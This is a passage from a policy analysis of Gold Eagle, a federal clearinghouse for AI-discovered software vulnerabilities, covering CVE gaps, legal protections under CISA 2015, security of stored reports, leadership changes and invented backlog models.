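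The disagreement partly depends on what "scale" means. The program can issue more identifiers by recruiting more numbering authorities, as in the pilot with OpenAI and Anthropic. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers by early August, which its representative believed was a record for one authority in a year. The count of recorded flaws kept climbing through the autumn, so numbering had evidently not stalled, and Cerkovnik seems to be right on that narrow point.

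Noble's concern is more serious if it applies to the people who examine each report. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said flawed reports had become so convincing that it was sometimes easier to fix the supposed problem than to establish whether it was real. Adding numbering authorities does not solve the problem of checking reports, and a bad record can spread to every database that copies it. The European Union's vulnerability database, for instance, is built around CVE identifiers.

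#### CISA on what CVE leaves out

On 25 August, CISA updated its implementation guidance for June's Directive 26-04. The question-and-answer section of the updated guidance tells agencies, "The CVE program is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities." *Policy Pulse* attributed this sentence to a directive rather than the guidance, which could suggest that CISA had issued a new directive.

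The guidance gives two examples of flaws that do not normally qualify for a CVE identifier: a weakness in a particular web application, which often exists on only one site, and a login or identity system with dangerous settings. CISA describes the exclusion as a feature that keeps the catalog usable, but adds that agencies should still repair such web applications.

A flaw without a CVE identifier can't enter the KEV catalog, even if attackers are using it every day. An agency that tracks only CVEs can fix every one on its list and still be exposed to such a flaw. If Gold Eagle's software identifies flaws by CVE number, it also needs another way to track findings that will never get one.

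### An invented flaw in a pump controller

Suppose an AI developer finds a flaw in a controller that water utilities use to operate pumps remotely. On 4 January 2027, the developer sends the finding to Gold Eagle in a batch of 500. A university researcher had reported the same flaw through VINCE-NT the day before. Gold Eagle's software classifies the finding as eligible for coordinated disclosure, and a CISA analyst notices the researcher's report and puts both finders in one case.

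The vendor confirms the flaw on 15 January. Because the vendor is a numbering authority, it reserves a CVE number that everyone in the case can use while the details stay under embargo. If the vendor weren't one, CISA could arrange a number instead.

On 1 March the vendor releases a patch and publishes the CVE record, and CISA publishes an advisory. The flaw appears in the NVD, where NIST may or may not analyze it. CISA separately adds data on exploitation, automation and technical impact. WaterISAC forwards the advisory to its members.

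On 20 March a utility that has not yet installed the patch finds an intruder in its network and reports the incident. CISA now has reliable evidence of exploitation, a CVE number and a clear remedy, so it adds the flaw to the KEV catalog. Federal agencies that run the same controller have three or 14 days to fix the flaw. Other utilities get another warning, but they can still wait until their next maintenance shutdown to patch.

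At several points, two programs could do the same work:

- Gold Eagle and CISA's analysts could both check whether the finding is new. They might also miss each other's reports, in which case the vendor would have two cases and possibly two embargo dates.
- The vendor and the AI developer could each assign a CVE number if the developer had joined the numbering pilot. Operators would then see two entries for one flaw until somebody withdrew one.
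- Gold Eagle, CISA's data team and NIST could all judge how serious the flaw is, using different methods.
- The utility could receive the same warning from the vendor, CISA, WaterISAC and Gold Eagle.

Repeated warnings about the same vulnerability do little harm if they agree. They are a nuisance if they use different names for the product, and a bigger problem if one advises immediate action and another allows 60 days. A shared CVE number mostly solves the naming problem, but consistent deadlines require an agreement about whose assessment the others will copy.

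If the flaw is in a website that a federal agency built for itself, the finder should report it through the agency disclosure platform. The flaw will probably get no CVE number, so it will have no NVD entry and can't enter the KEV catalog. Most of the programs in the table will never receive a report of it, and they don't need one if the agency repairs the site promptly.

### Was a new clearinghouse necessary?

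Alex Stamos of Corridor thinks the government should have repaired its existing system. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities, but that the Trump administration then hollowed out the agency, ended an important way of working with industry, and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators. The way of working with industry he meant was probably the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a framework for confidential talks that the Department of Homeland Security ended in March 2025. "We should go back to the system that we had set up for this," he said. He wants the government to restaff CISA and rebuild those relationships.

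The law mostly supports him. Section 659 makes CISA's center responsible for receiving information about vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and sharing ways to counter them. It also directs the center to work with other agencies to reduce unnecessary duplication when they share information about cyber risks. The table also supports him on delivery, since CISA already publishes advisories, runs the collaborative and works with sector centers. A new program adds little there unless it reaches operators that these channels miss.

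His proposal is less convincing for bulk reports. Rebuilding relationships would help CISA warn a water utility, but it would not help an analyst sort 6,000 findings from one AI developer. Cerkovnik said her team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August, a clear increase from a year earlier. The hypothetical batch of 1,000 reports in the discussion of duplicates contained 420 real flaws. If all of them needed a federal coordinator, they would more than double the team's caseload. CISA would need better software as well as more people, and Cerkovnik said the agency was looking for ways to automate triage.

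Supporters of Gold Eagle describe this gap, and CISA gave it as the reason for building new tools. Bob Costello, formerly of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that sorting and ranking now have to happen "at machine speed". Katie Moussouris is skeptical of much of the program but sees value in sorting reports before they reach maintainers.

Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, accepts that the existing structures may need more resources but questions why the government needed a separate clearinghouse instead of strengthening them. His objection is harder to answer than Stamos's because nearly everything CISA has said about Gold Eagle describes an improvement to VINCE. CISA could have bought or built the same sorting software for its own disclosure program under its existing legal authority, without a new name or a role for Treasury. Analysts' need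 for better tools is therefore weak evidence that the country needed another program.

The better argument for a new body is that some of its duties have no equivalent elsewhere in the table. None of the older programs divides up scanning among agencies and companies, and none has a joint team of government and industry engineers to help write patches. A disclosure coordinator waits for reports, so it would be poorly suited to deciding which software to search next. Treasury's relationships with banks and the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers could also help with this work. However, these duties are the parts of Gold Eagle with the fewest public details. Ringler's question will have a reasonable answer if they become substantial, but he will have been right that CISA could have done it alone if the clearinghouse remains mainly a way to sort reports for VINCE.

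The federal government has added a program before when an older one fell behind. In 2024, after the NVD slowed, CISA launched Vulnrichment, the data service that Snow's notice announced. It gave defenders useful information that NIST was not supplying, and it operated within an existing agency, much as Ringler would prefer. But in June 2026, CISA's data still covered fewer than half of all CVEs by Garrity's count, and NIST had stopped trying to analyze the rest. The two programs were describing some of the same flaws while many others had no federal analysis. Gold Eagle and CISA's disclosure team could end up in the same position unless they agree on which reports each will handle.

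## Legal protection for participants and security of the stored reports

Gold Eagle is voluntary, so a bank or utility that finds a flaw can report it only to the vendor. Reporting it to the government as well may protect other companies, but it creates a record that the reporting company no longer controls. Its lawyers will want to know who could use that record against the company, and its security team who might steal it.

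### What companies may share under CISA 2015

The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency with the same initials. The law covers two kinds of information, and the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains both with examples.

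A **cyber threat indicator** is information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or weakness. It can describe a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, suspicious probing of a network, or the harm an incident caused. The law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, even if it hasn't harmed anyone.

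A flaw that a bank finds by scanning its own code therefore qualifies. One of the guidance's examples is a software publisher sharing a vulnerability it found in its own software. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. But the definition depends on what the information describes, so it shouldn't matter whether a person or a model found the flaw.

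A utility has a little more reason for doubt because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the definitions don't explicitly cover operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps. The guidance does include an example of a researcher sharing a way to get unauthorized access to an industrial control system, but the guidance lacks the force of law, so a court could disagree.

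A **defensive measure** is something that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, such as a patch or a firewall rule. The definition excludes anything that breaks into or substantially harms other people's systems without their consent, so a bank couldn't rely on the law to share a tool for hacking into an attacker's server.

The word "necessary" also limits what a company can safely attach. Suppose a bank sends a description of a flaw, a working proof of concept, a screenshot with customers' account numbers, and an internal email in which a manager postpones the fix. The description and the proof of concept qualify. The bank must remove the account numbers, because companies have to take out personal information they know isn't directly related to the threat. The email probably isn't needed to describe the flaw, so the bank could legally send it, but the act's protections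 wouldn't cover it.

### What the law protects against

The table summarizes the main protections in the U.S. Code and the Congressional Research Service's account of them.

| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing an indicator as the act allows | Doesn't excuse the flaw or a failure to fix it |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other deal with threats | Only for cybersecurity purposes |
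| Public records | Agencies must withhold the information from federal, state and local records requests | Doesn't cover unrelated material in the same report |
| Legal privilege | Sharing doesn't waive an existing privilege or trade-secret protection | Doesn't make ordinary documents privileged |
| Regulatory use | Agencies can't use the information to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities | Agencies may use it to inform cybersecurity rules |

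The antitrust protection would protect two banks that compared flaws in the same payment software, but it wouldn't cover an agreement between them to boycott the vendor until it lowered its prices.

A company can also mark what it shares as its own commercial, financial and proprietary information. This could matter to a bank reporting a flaw in software it wrote, because the technical details may reveal how its systems work.

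### Does it matter where the report goes?

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the federal government electronically generally also has to use the process that the Department of Homeland Security runs for this purpose. The guidance lists ways to do this, including an automated system, a web form, email, other programs in the department, and industry sharing organizations. The protections on public records, privilege and regulatory use are broader, because they apply to anything provided to the government under the act.

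**A report to CISA** has the strongest case for legal protection, because the agency belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and hosts VINCE-NT. But a website run by the department isn't automatically part of the process the law describes. A cautious company would ask CISA to confirm in writing that VINCE-NT and Gold Eagle's bulk channel are both part of that process.

**A report through Carnegie Mellon's platform** is more complicated because the guidance treats each transmission as a separate act of sharing, and each sender must follow the rules. The act also protects a bank's report to the university, as sharing between private organizations. If the university then forwards the report to CISA, the university must itself meet the conditions for sharing with the government. However, a court might decide that the bank was reporting to the government from the start, because the university's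 Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research center. This risk matters less now that reports intended for CISA have to go through VINCE-NT.

**A report sent straight to Treasury** has the least certain legal protection. The president may designate another agency to run a second channel after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice. Treasury is eligible because it is one of the seven "appropriate Federal entities" in the U.S. Code, but the law rules out the Department of Defense and the NSA. A company should therefore ask whether Trump has designated Treasury before sending a report there.

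Without a designation, the company would need one of the law's exceptions. One covers a regulated company's communications with its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat. A national bank might be able to use this exception, because its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of Treasury. But the law defines a threat as an action, and a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit isn't an action. A water utility couldn't use the exception, because Treasury doesn't regulate water utilities.

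Another exception allows follow-up discussions about an indicator a company has already shared, so both sides can describe the threat or develop a defense. Both companies are probably safest if they report to CISA first and then talk to Treasury.

### Could sharing still get a bank into trouble?

Two days after the White House announced Gold Eagle, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that contributing vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. CISA 2015 addresses part of this concern, but its protections have gaps.

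Suppose a bank finds a flaw in its customer website on 1 March and reports it two days later. On 20 May the flaw is still unfixed, and attackers use it to steal customers' data. The customers can sue the bank for leaving the flaw open, but not for sharing it. Their lawyers could demand the bank's records, which would show that it had known about the flaw for 80 days. Reporting the flaw added more documents and more people who knew the date, but it didn't create this problem.

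A regulator might also learn about the flaw during an ordinary examination. The law restricts what agencies do with the information a bank shares, but it doesn't stop examiners from reading the bank's internal records. Because the restriction protects "lawful activities", an agency might argue that it doesn't apply to a bank whose slow patching broke a security rule. Treasury could reassure banks by denying examiners access to Gold Eagle's reports.

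The risk is much lower when the flaw is in a vendor's product. A bank can then describe the product without revealing whether the bank uses it or how quickly the bank patches. The bank may also be able to report through an industry center that removes its name.

Wiley Rein suggests in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that companies start with CISA 2015 and then look for further protection in Gold Eagle's participation contract or other administration policies. A contract could list who may see a report, limit its use, set a date for deleting it and promise a quick warning if someone steals it. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so a bank's agreement with Treasury wouldn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.

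The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 may also help. It lets companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security sensitive information about the security of critical infrastructure. If the information qualifies, it is exempt from public-records requests, and neither regulators nor people suing the company may directly use the submission. The law has no expiry date, but it has its own conditions and is less useful to a company that wants to share a flaw quickly with many others.

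### A law that keeps expiring

CISA 2015 originally ran for ten years, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies may still share information during a lapse, but the law protects only information they shared before it began.

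After the second lapse, Congress extended the law to 30 September 2026. It then extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Senate passed that bill on 8 August, and the House later approved it by 370 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

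Three days before the December deadline, lawmakers introduced a House bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again. As of 8 December, neither chamber had voted on the bill, and senators were still negotiating a larger package (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

#### The dispute in the Senate

Renewal has support from both parties and the Trump administration. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment "would protect freedom of speech" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

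Paul objects mostly to the agency, whose earlier work on disinformation he regards as a threat to free speech. The Biden administration denied that the work limited speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency. Paul's amendment concerns a different subject from the exchange of technical information about attacks.

Peters has sponsored two bills that would renew the law through fiscal year 2035, one of which would also have applied the protections retroactively to the 2025 lapse. The House version of the annual defense bill included a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version did not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among the industries that wanted it (DiMolfetta,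 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

A long renewal looks more likely in 2027. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who co-sponsored Peters' original ten-year bill, to lead the committee once her party takes control of the Senate.

#### How much does Gold Eagle depend on it?

In July, a senior White House official told reporters that CISA 2015 made Gold Eagle possible and that the effort is "fundamentally challenged" without the law's reauthorization, The Record reported.

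That claim is probably too strong for basic report intake, since people reported vulnerabilities to CERT/CC for 27 years before the law existed. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long renewal.

But Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This matters more for Gold Eagle than for an established group, because the clearinghouse must persuade companies to send a new kind of report to a new program. Experts raised a similar concern with the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. The office reported in November that uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy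 Times. A bank's lawyers may also hesitate to approve a permanent reporting system when the law behind it could expire every few months.

Daniel prefers a medium-length renewal, which would give Congress time to update the definitions for AI. He thinks the present wording could cover much of what companies need to share, but he would like it to mention newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. The change isn't needed to cover ordinary software flaws.

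### What the government may do with an unpatched flaw

A company that reports a flaw to help defenders may worry that a spy agency will use it instead. CISA 2015 limits this risk, because the government may use what it receives only for the purposes listed in the U.S. Code. They are:

- protecting computer systems and information from threats and vulnerabilities
- identifying a threat or a vulnerability
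- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism
- dealing with a serious threat to a child
- investigating crimes related to those threats to life or the economy, and certain others such as computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

Using a reported flaw to read a foreign ministry's email doesn't fit easily into this list. Hacking a terrorist's phone to prevent a specific attack might fit, and officials could argue that breaking into a criminal group's server protects American networks. The law requires audits, as well as penalties for officials who knowingly break its rules, but an outsider would be unlikely to notice misuse. The limits apply only to information that the government receives under the act, so the NSA could still use a reported flaw that it had also found independently.

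If a bank reports a flaw while the act isn't in force, it loses both its protection from lawsuits and the act's limits on what the government may do with the report. That is a good reason to agree on permitted uses in a contract.

#### Who else in the government sees it

Trump's order gives the NSA an advisory role in Gold Eagle. CISA 2015 bars the NSA from running a channel for incoming reports, but it doesn't stop the agency from receiving them. The act's procedures must ensure that indicators reach all seven appropriate entities, including the Department of Defense, to which the NSA belongs. The others are the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

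This requirement suits a list of suspicious internet addresses, which becomes more useful the more widely it is shared, much better than it suits a report of an unpatched flaw. If 20 people in each of the six entities outside Homeland Security saw such a report, and each had the one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it used in the earlier example about warnings, those 120 people would add about an 11% chance of a leak (1 − 0.999^120).

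Agencies may have some discretion to avoid this. For reports outside the automated system, the law forbids only "unnecessary" delay, and officials could reasonably argue that waiting for a patch is necessary. Within that system, all seven agency heads would have to agree on any delay and apply it uniformly. A company would therefore be wise to ask which rule applies to its report and when the other agencies will see it.

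#### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a federal agency learns of a flaw that the public doesn't know about, it may want to keep the flaw secret for spying or law enforcement. Agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, a board of representatives from several agencies considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm the flaw could do, and how valuable it would be for intelligence. The NSA is the board's secretariat.

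The equities process charter excludes flaws that come from security researchers and are intended for rapid disclosure, so most outside reports to Gold Eagle should go to the vendor without debate over their intelligence value. Where CISA 2015 applies, it is also stricter than the equities process, because it prohibits any use it doesn't list instead of weighing that use against the benefits of disclosure.

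Flaws that the government finds on its own are harder to classify. If a government engineer uses Mythos to find a flaw in a foreign-made router, no outside researcher has reported it, so CISA 2015's limits on shared information don't obviously apply, though the equities process presumably does.

Section 2(d) of the order doesn't mention the process, and neither does Wiley Rein's advice to companies considering Gold Eagle. A simple public rule would help, such as a promise that every flaw in the clearinghouse will be reported to the affected vendor, whoever found it. The government might be reluctant to disclose some of its own discoveries, but participants who suspected it of keeping flaws from the clearinghouse for other uses would have good reason to report elsewhere.

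### Why the store is worth stealing

A clearinghouse has to collect the information attackers want in order to get flaws repaired before attackers find them. By breaking into its central store, a thief could take reports that would otherwise have to be stolen from many vendors separately. The clearinghouse would already have removed the false reports and ranked the rest by seriousness, and its records of affected products could help the thief choose targets.

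Smaller stores of vulnerability reports have been breached before. In 2015, Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had used a privileged user's stolen password to enter its bug-tracking system and access 185 private bugs, 53 of them severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of the 53, but it believed the intruder had used at least one of the others to attack Firefox users.

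The number of live flaws in a store depends on how quickly they arrive and how long they stay unpatched. If 100 real flaws arrived each week and each took ten weeks to patch, the store would hold about 1,000 (100 × 10). Cutting the patch time to five weeks would halve that number. But if patches can't keep up with reports, the total keeps growing. If a store received about 150 reports a week and about 23 were patched, as with Anthropic's reports, it would gain about 6,600 unresolved reports in a year, though some would turn out to be false.

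Gold Eagle gives attackers another place to steal flaws, and its validated flaws in obscure industrial equipment could save them a lot of work. A theft would be less damaging than if the clearinghouse's secrets existed nowhere else, because vendors, AI developers and the private hubs already hold many of the same findings, and attackers can search for flaws with their own models. Reports can also leak without a break-in, as the early disclosure of October's PHP flaws illustrates.

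#### The government's recent record

*US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, had taken some systems offline. The bureau extended deadlines for affected filers while it investigated. A bank may consider the incident when deciding whether to give Treasury another kind of sensitive report, although the incident isn't evidence that anyone accessed Gold Eagle.

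CISA has had lapses too, including one involving exposed cloud keys, which are credentials that software uses to log in to online services. Anyone who finds a key may be able to use it until its owner cancels it. An earlier case is more relevant to the risk of storing reports in one place. In 2024, CISA told chemical companies that an intruder might have accessed a system containing their facilities' security plans and vulnerability assessments, although it had found no evidence of stolen data.

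Four financial trade groups had already written to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after a series of breaches, urging an overhaul of how federal financial regulators manage sensitive data, according to Banking Exchange's *Banking Groups Urge Treasury to Strengthen Cybersecurity*. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, reports that regulators have since said they will tell banks within 72 hours when the regulators' own systems are breached. That promise is in an unenforceable memo, whereas a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report a serious breach to regulators.

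72 hours could be far too long for an unpatched flaw. Attackers took about 90 minutes to start exploiting the WordPress flaw in July. If someone steals a working proof of concept from Gold Eagle, the vendor and the most exposed operators need to hear about it the same day, even if investigators don't yet know how the theft happened.

### How to protect the store

The public knows little about Gold Eagle's own safeguards, except that CISA has promised secure file sharing in VINCE-NT. That platform presumably also limits each case to invited participants, as the older one does.

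Common security practices can reduce the damage from a break-in. Access should be limited, so that an analyst working on water systems can't open banking cases. Each person should need a second proof of identity as well as a password, and the system should stop anyone who suddenly downloads hundreds of reports. After a breach, Mozilla tightened authentication and reduced both the number of privileged users and what each could do.

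The clearinghouse could also keep only a case number, a product name and a contact in its main database, and store the technical description and proof of concept encrypted on another system. An analyst could then see that a case existed without being able to reproduce the flaw. But deduplication software compares technical details, so it would need access to both systems and would become an obvious target. Running it on an isolated network would reduce that risk.

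Keeping reports for only a short time is harder. Once a vendor confirms it can reproduce a flaw, the clearinghouse could delete its copy of the proof of concept and keep only a brief summary. That would leave much less to steal, but analysts need the full reports to undo wrong merges and the proofs to test finished patches. A reasonable compromise would be to move proofs to offline storage after the vendor confirms them and delete them a set time after the patch comes out.

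CISA 2015 requires guidelines on how long agencies may keep indicators and how they protect them, but the guidelines mainly concern personal information. A report could help someone shut down a water plant even if it contained no personal information. Participants would therefore need a separate commitment on how long the government keeps reports of unpatched flaws, preferably one that stays in force when the law expires.

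## Who runs Gold Eagle, its capacity, and how to tell whether it works

Public accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle, and so on who has the authority to keep a promise to delete stored reports. Trump ordered Treasury to "form" the clearinghouse but did not specify who would run it afterwards. CyberScoop reported at the launch that Treasury would manage it, with contributions from CISA and other parts of government. A day later, SC Media wrote that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations. CISA said in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. GovCIO Media & Research reported that CISA had released Gold Eagle "in collaboration with" Treasury, which nearly reverses the roles in CyberScoop's account.

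These accounts are consistent if Treasury is responsible for the program while CISA handles the reports with its own staff and software. That seems the most likely arrangement because CISA already had a disclosure team and a platform, but officials have not publicly confirmed it.

The answer would matter if the agencies disagreed. Suppose one flaw affects both payment software and hospital equipment, and the payment vendor has a patch six weeks before the hospital vendor. Treasury might want to publish immediately to protect banks, while CISA might want to wait for the hospitals. Companies can't tell from the public documents which agency would decide.

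### Why Treasury leads

One reason for Treasury's role is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They presumably had to deal with AI findings before most other industries, and Treasury already worked with the banks.

The politics behind the order Trump signed probably also made the Treasury Department a natural choice to carry it out. Frazier (2026) writes in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the administration to take the hacking ability of new AI models seriously. Frazier cites a Politico report that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was moving too slowly. Trump pulled an earlier draft of the order hours before a planned signing, reportedly because David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that it might slow American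 developers.

Cairncross's office could also have led Gold Eagle. Congress created it in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across agencies, which is much of what a clearinghouse needs. But Frazier points out that the office has few powers of its own and can't oversee other agencies' cyber spending. It would therefore have struggled to find money for analysts.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security objects to Treasury leading the clearinghouse because vulnerability coordination depends on trust. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the people who find and fix flaws have trusted CERT/CC for decades and already work with CISA, but that Treasury lacks those relationships and the mission. Other experts told the outlet that Treasury lacked the expertise.

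Her objection is strongest outside finance. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library has probably never dealt with Treasury, and Bessent's launch statement was mostly about protecting the financial system. But if finders and maintainers deal only with CISA's platform and analysts, they may hardly notice who is in charge. Treasury's lead could matter more in deciding which software to scan, because a department that knows banks well might overlook the programs that run water plants. On the other hand, a cabinet secretary probably has a better chance than the head of CISA of persuading other departments to lend engineers.

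### Money and staff

The White House said Gold Eagle would rely on existing resources, so its analysts have to be paid from budgets that already fund other work. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC lacked the funding for "enough analysts to handle a program of this size". According to the article, reports could wait weeks or months for human review without more money.

CISA has since moved its own cases to VINCE-NT, so Gold Eagle's findings may now go to CISA's analysts instead, which could shift the shortage to CISA. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that CISA went through widespread buyouts and layoffs early in Trump's second term. *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June the agency was preparing to expand hiring after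 a year of cuts. By late November, roughly 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance checks, and CISA planned at least 600 further hires.

A thousand new employees could make a big difference once they start work, but the published totals don't show how many would work on vulnerabilities. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, complained that Trump's nominee to lead CISA, Mike LoSapio, had failed to explain why the agency needed more resources.

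The National Cyber Director's office is much smaller. Trump's budget would keep it at 85 full-time employees and cut its funding by $3 million, according to Frazier. The office's budget covers policy coordination across the whole government, so one can infer little from it about what Gold Eagle costs.

### The November reorganization

On 19 November 2026, Trump announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross. Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had reportedly pushed to remove Cairncross, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

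Davies was acting director for only a few days. Trump then decided to nominate her for the permanent position, and a nominee can't also serve as acting director (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). Jay Clayton became acting director, with Davies as senior adviser. Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence and coordinates the administration's AI policy (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Several senators have placed holds on LoSapio's nomination, which will probably delay any confirmation until 2027.

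The changes may go beyond personnel. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House was reorganizing its "operational and policy structure for cyber". Sabin, Starks, and Isenstadt and Curi describe the new leadership but don't mention Gold Eagle. Treasury's duty under the order remains the same.

The changes could still affect the clearinghouse indirectly. The order requires Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, and acting officials now hold both jobs. They may be reluctant to commit staff to a long project that their successors might run differently. Cairncross was also one of the few officials who had publicly explained how Gold Eagle worked.

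Clayton's two roles may worry companies that fear a spy agency will exploit the flaws they report. The legal limits on using those reports haven't changed, but the country's top intelligence official now also leads an office that Treasury must consult about the clearinghouse. The overlap should be temporary, since a senior official told Sabin that Clayton intends to serve only until the Senate confirms Davies.

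### An invented queue

A simple formula shows how quickly unread reports can pile up:

Backlog = weeks × (reports per week × share the software passes on − cases closed per week)

Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports a week. Its software removes 80% of them as false or duplicate and passes the other 200 to 20 human analysts. Each analyst closes eight cases a week, so together they close 160. The backlog grows by 40 cases a week and reaches 1,040 after 26 weeks. If the analysts take cases in order, a new one then waits six and a half weeks (1,040 ÷ 160).

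The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented scenario | Cases reaching analysts each week | Cases they can close each week | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 200 | 160 | 1,040 | 6.5 weeks |
| Two more analysts | 200 | 176 | 624 | 3.5 weeks |
| 10% fewer reports | 180 | 160 | 520 | 3.3 weeks |
| Software removes 84% | 160 | 160 | 0 | None |
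| Software removes 76% | 240 | 160 | 2,080 | 13 weeks |
| Twice as many reports | 400 | 160 | 6,240 | 39 weeks |

Of the figures the clearinghouse controls, the share of reports that software removes matters most. Raising it from 80% to 84% reduces the share that people have to read from 20% to 16%. That is a fifth less work and enough to clear the backlog, which would otherwise require five more analysts. Lowering it from 80% to 76% doubles the backlog.

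The number of incoming reports could matter even more, and the clearinghouse has little control over it. If reports doubled, even the better software would leave a backlog of 4,160. A doubling is plausible, since participants in the CVE forum's survey described increases of at least tenfold.

The removal rate is also the easiest figure to raise by doing worse work. Software that removes 84% of reports discards 40 more a week than software that removes 80%. If a quarter of those 40 described real flaws that nobody else had reported, the clearinghouse would lose 260 such flaws in six months while its queue looked empty. That is another reason to recheck a sample of the rejections.

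CISA's caseload suggests that 200 new cases a week would be very hard to handle. Its team had 360 to 400 cases open at a time in August. If each stayed open for ten weeks, an invented figure, the team would finish at most about 40 a week. This is only a rough estimate, because some cases take far less work than others.

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that one organization can handle far less than all the software used in critical infrastructure and all the important open-source packages. Her advice is "Don't boil the ocean". In the invented queue, the clearinghouse could follow this advice by accepting bulk findings only for certain kinds of software until its analysts caught up.

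### Published results

Gold Eagle's administrators could replace the invented numbers with real ones, but they don't appear to have done so. Two news searches, one aimed at articles published after 1 September 2026, found no count of reports received, validated or patched, and no list of participants. Figures may exist in congressional testimony or Government Accountability Office reports, which the searches did not cover.

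There is good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but attackers would learn very little from totals. Anthropic already publishes totals for the flaws its models find.

Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that Treasury should publicize success stories to build trust. Such stories could persuade companies to take part, especially if a well-known maintainer confirmed that the clearinghouse had saved time. But one success story doesn't show how many other flaws Gold Eagle handled badly or never got to.

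### Measures of success and how they can mislead

**Time from report to validation** shows whether the clearinghouse is keeping up, but an average over completed validations leaves out the reports still waiting. Suppose Gold Eagle receives 100 reports, validates 60 in two days each, and hasn't looked at the other 40 after two months. The average is still two days. The share of all reports validated within a week, here 60%, is a better measure. The clearinghouse also has to keep its standard of proof constant, because it could become faster by accepting a model's opinion instead of a working demonstration.

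**Time to patch** is closer to what people care about, but it depends heavily on which flaws the clearinghouse handles. Suppose minor flaws took 20 days to patch before the launch and serious ones took 60, and these times then fell to 15 and 50 days. If the mix of flaws also shifts from 80% minor to 80% serious, the average rises from 28 days to 43, even though maintainers patch both kinds faster. Gold Eagle could easily cause such a shift by sending maintainers fewer trivial reports. It should therefore publish separate figures for each level of severity and include flaws that still have no patch.

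**Duplicates avoided** is the hardest figure to interpret. The clearinghouse can count the reports it merges, but that count will also rise if it merges reports wrongly or persuades ten people to report a flaw they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If deconfliction works, some duplicate reports will never exist, so nobody can count them directly. Asking a sample of maintainers how many duplicates they receive each month would be more informative, because that is the burden Gold Eagle is supposed to reduce.

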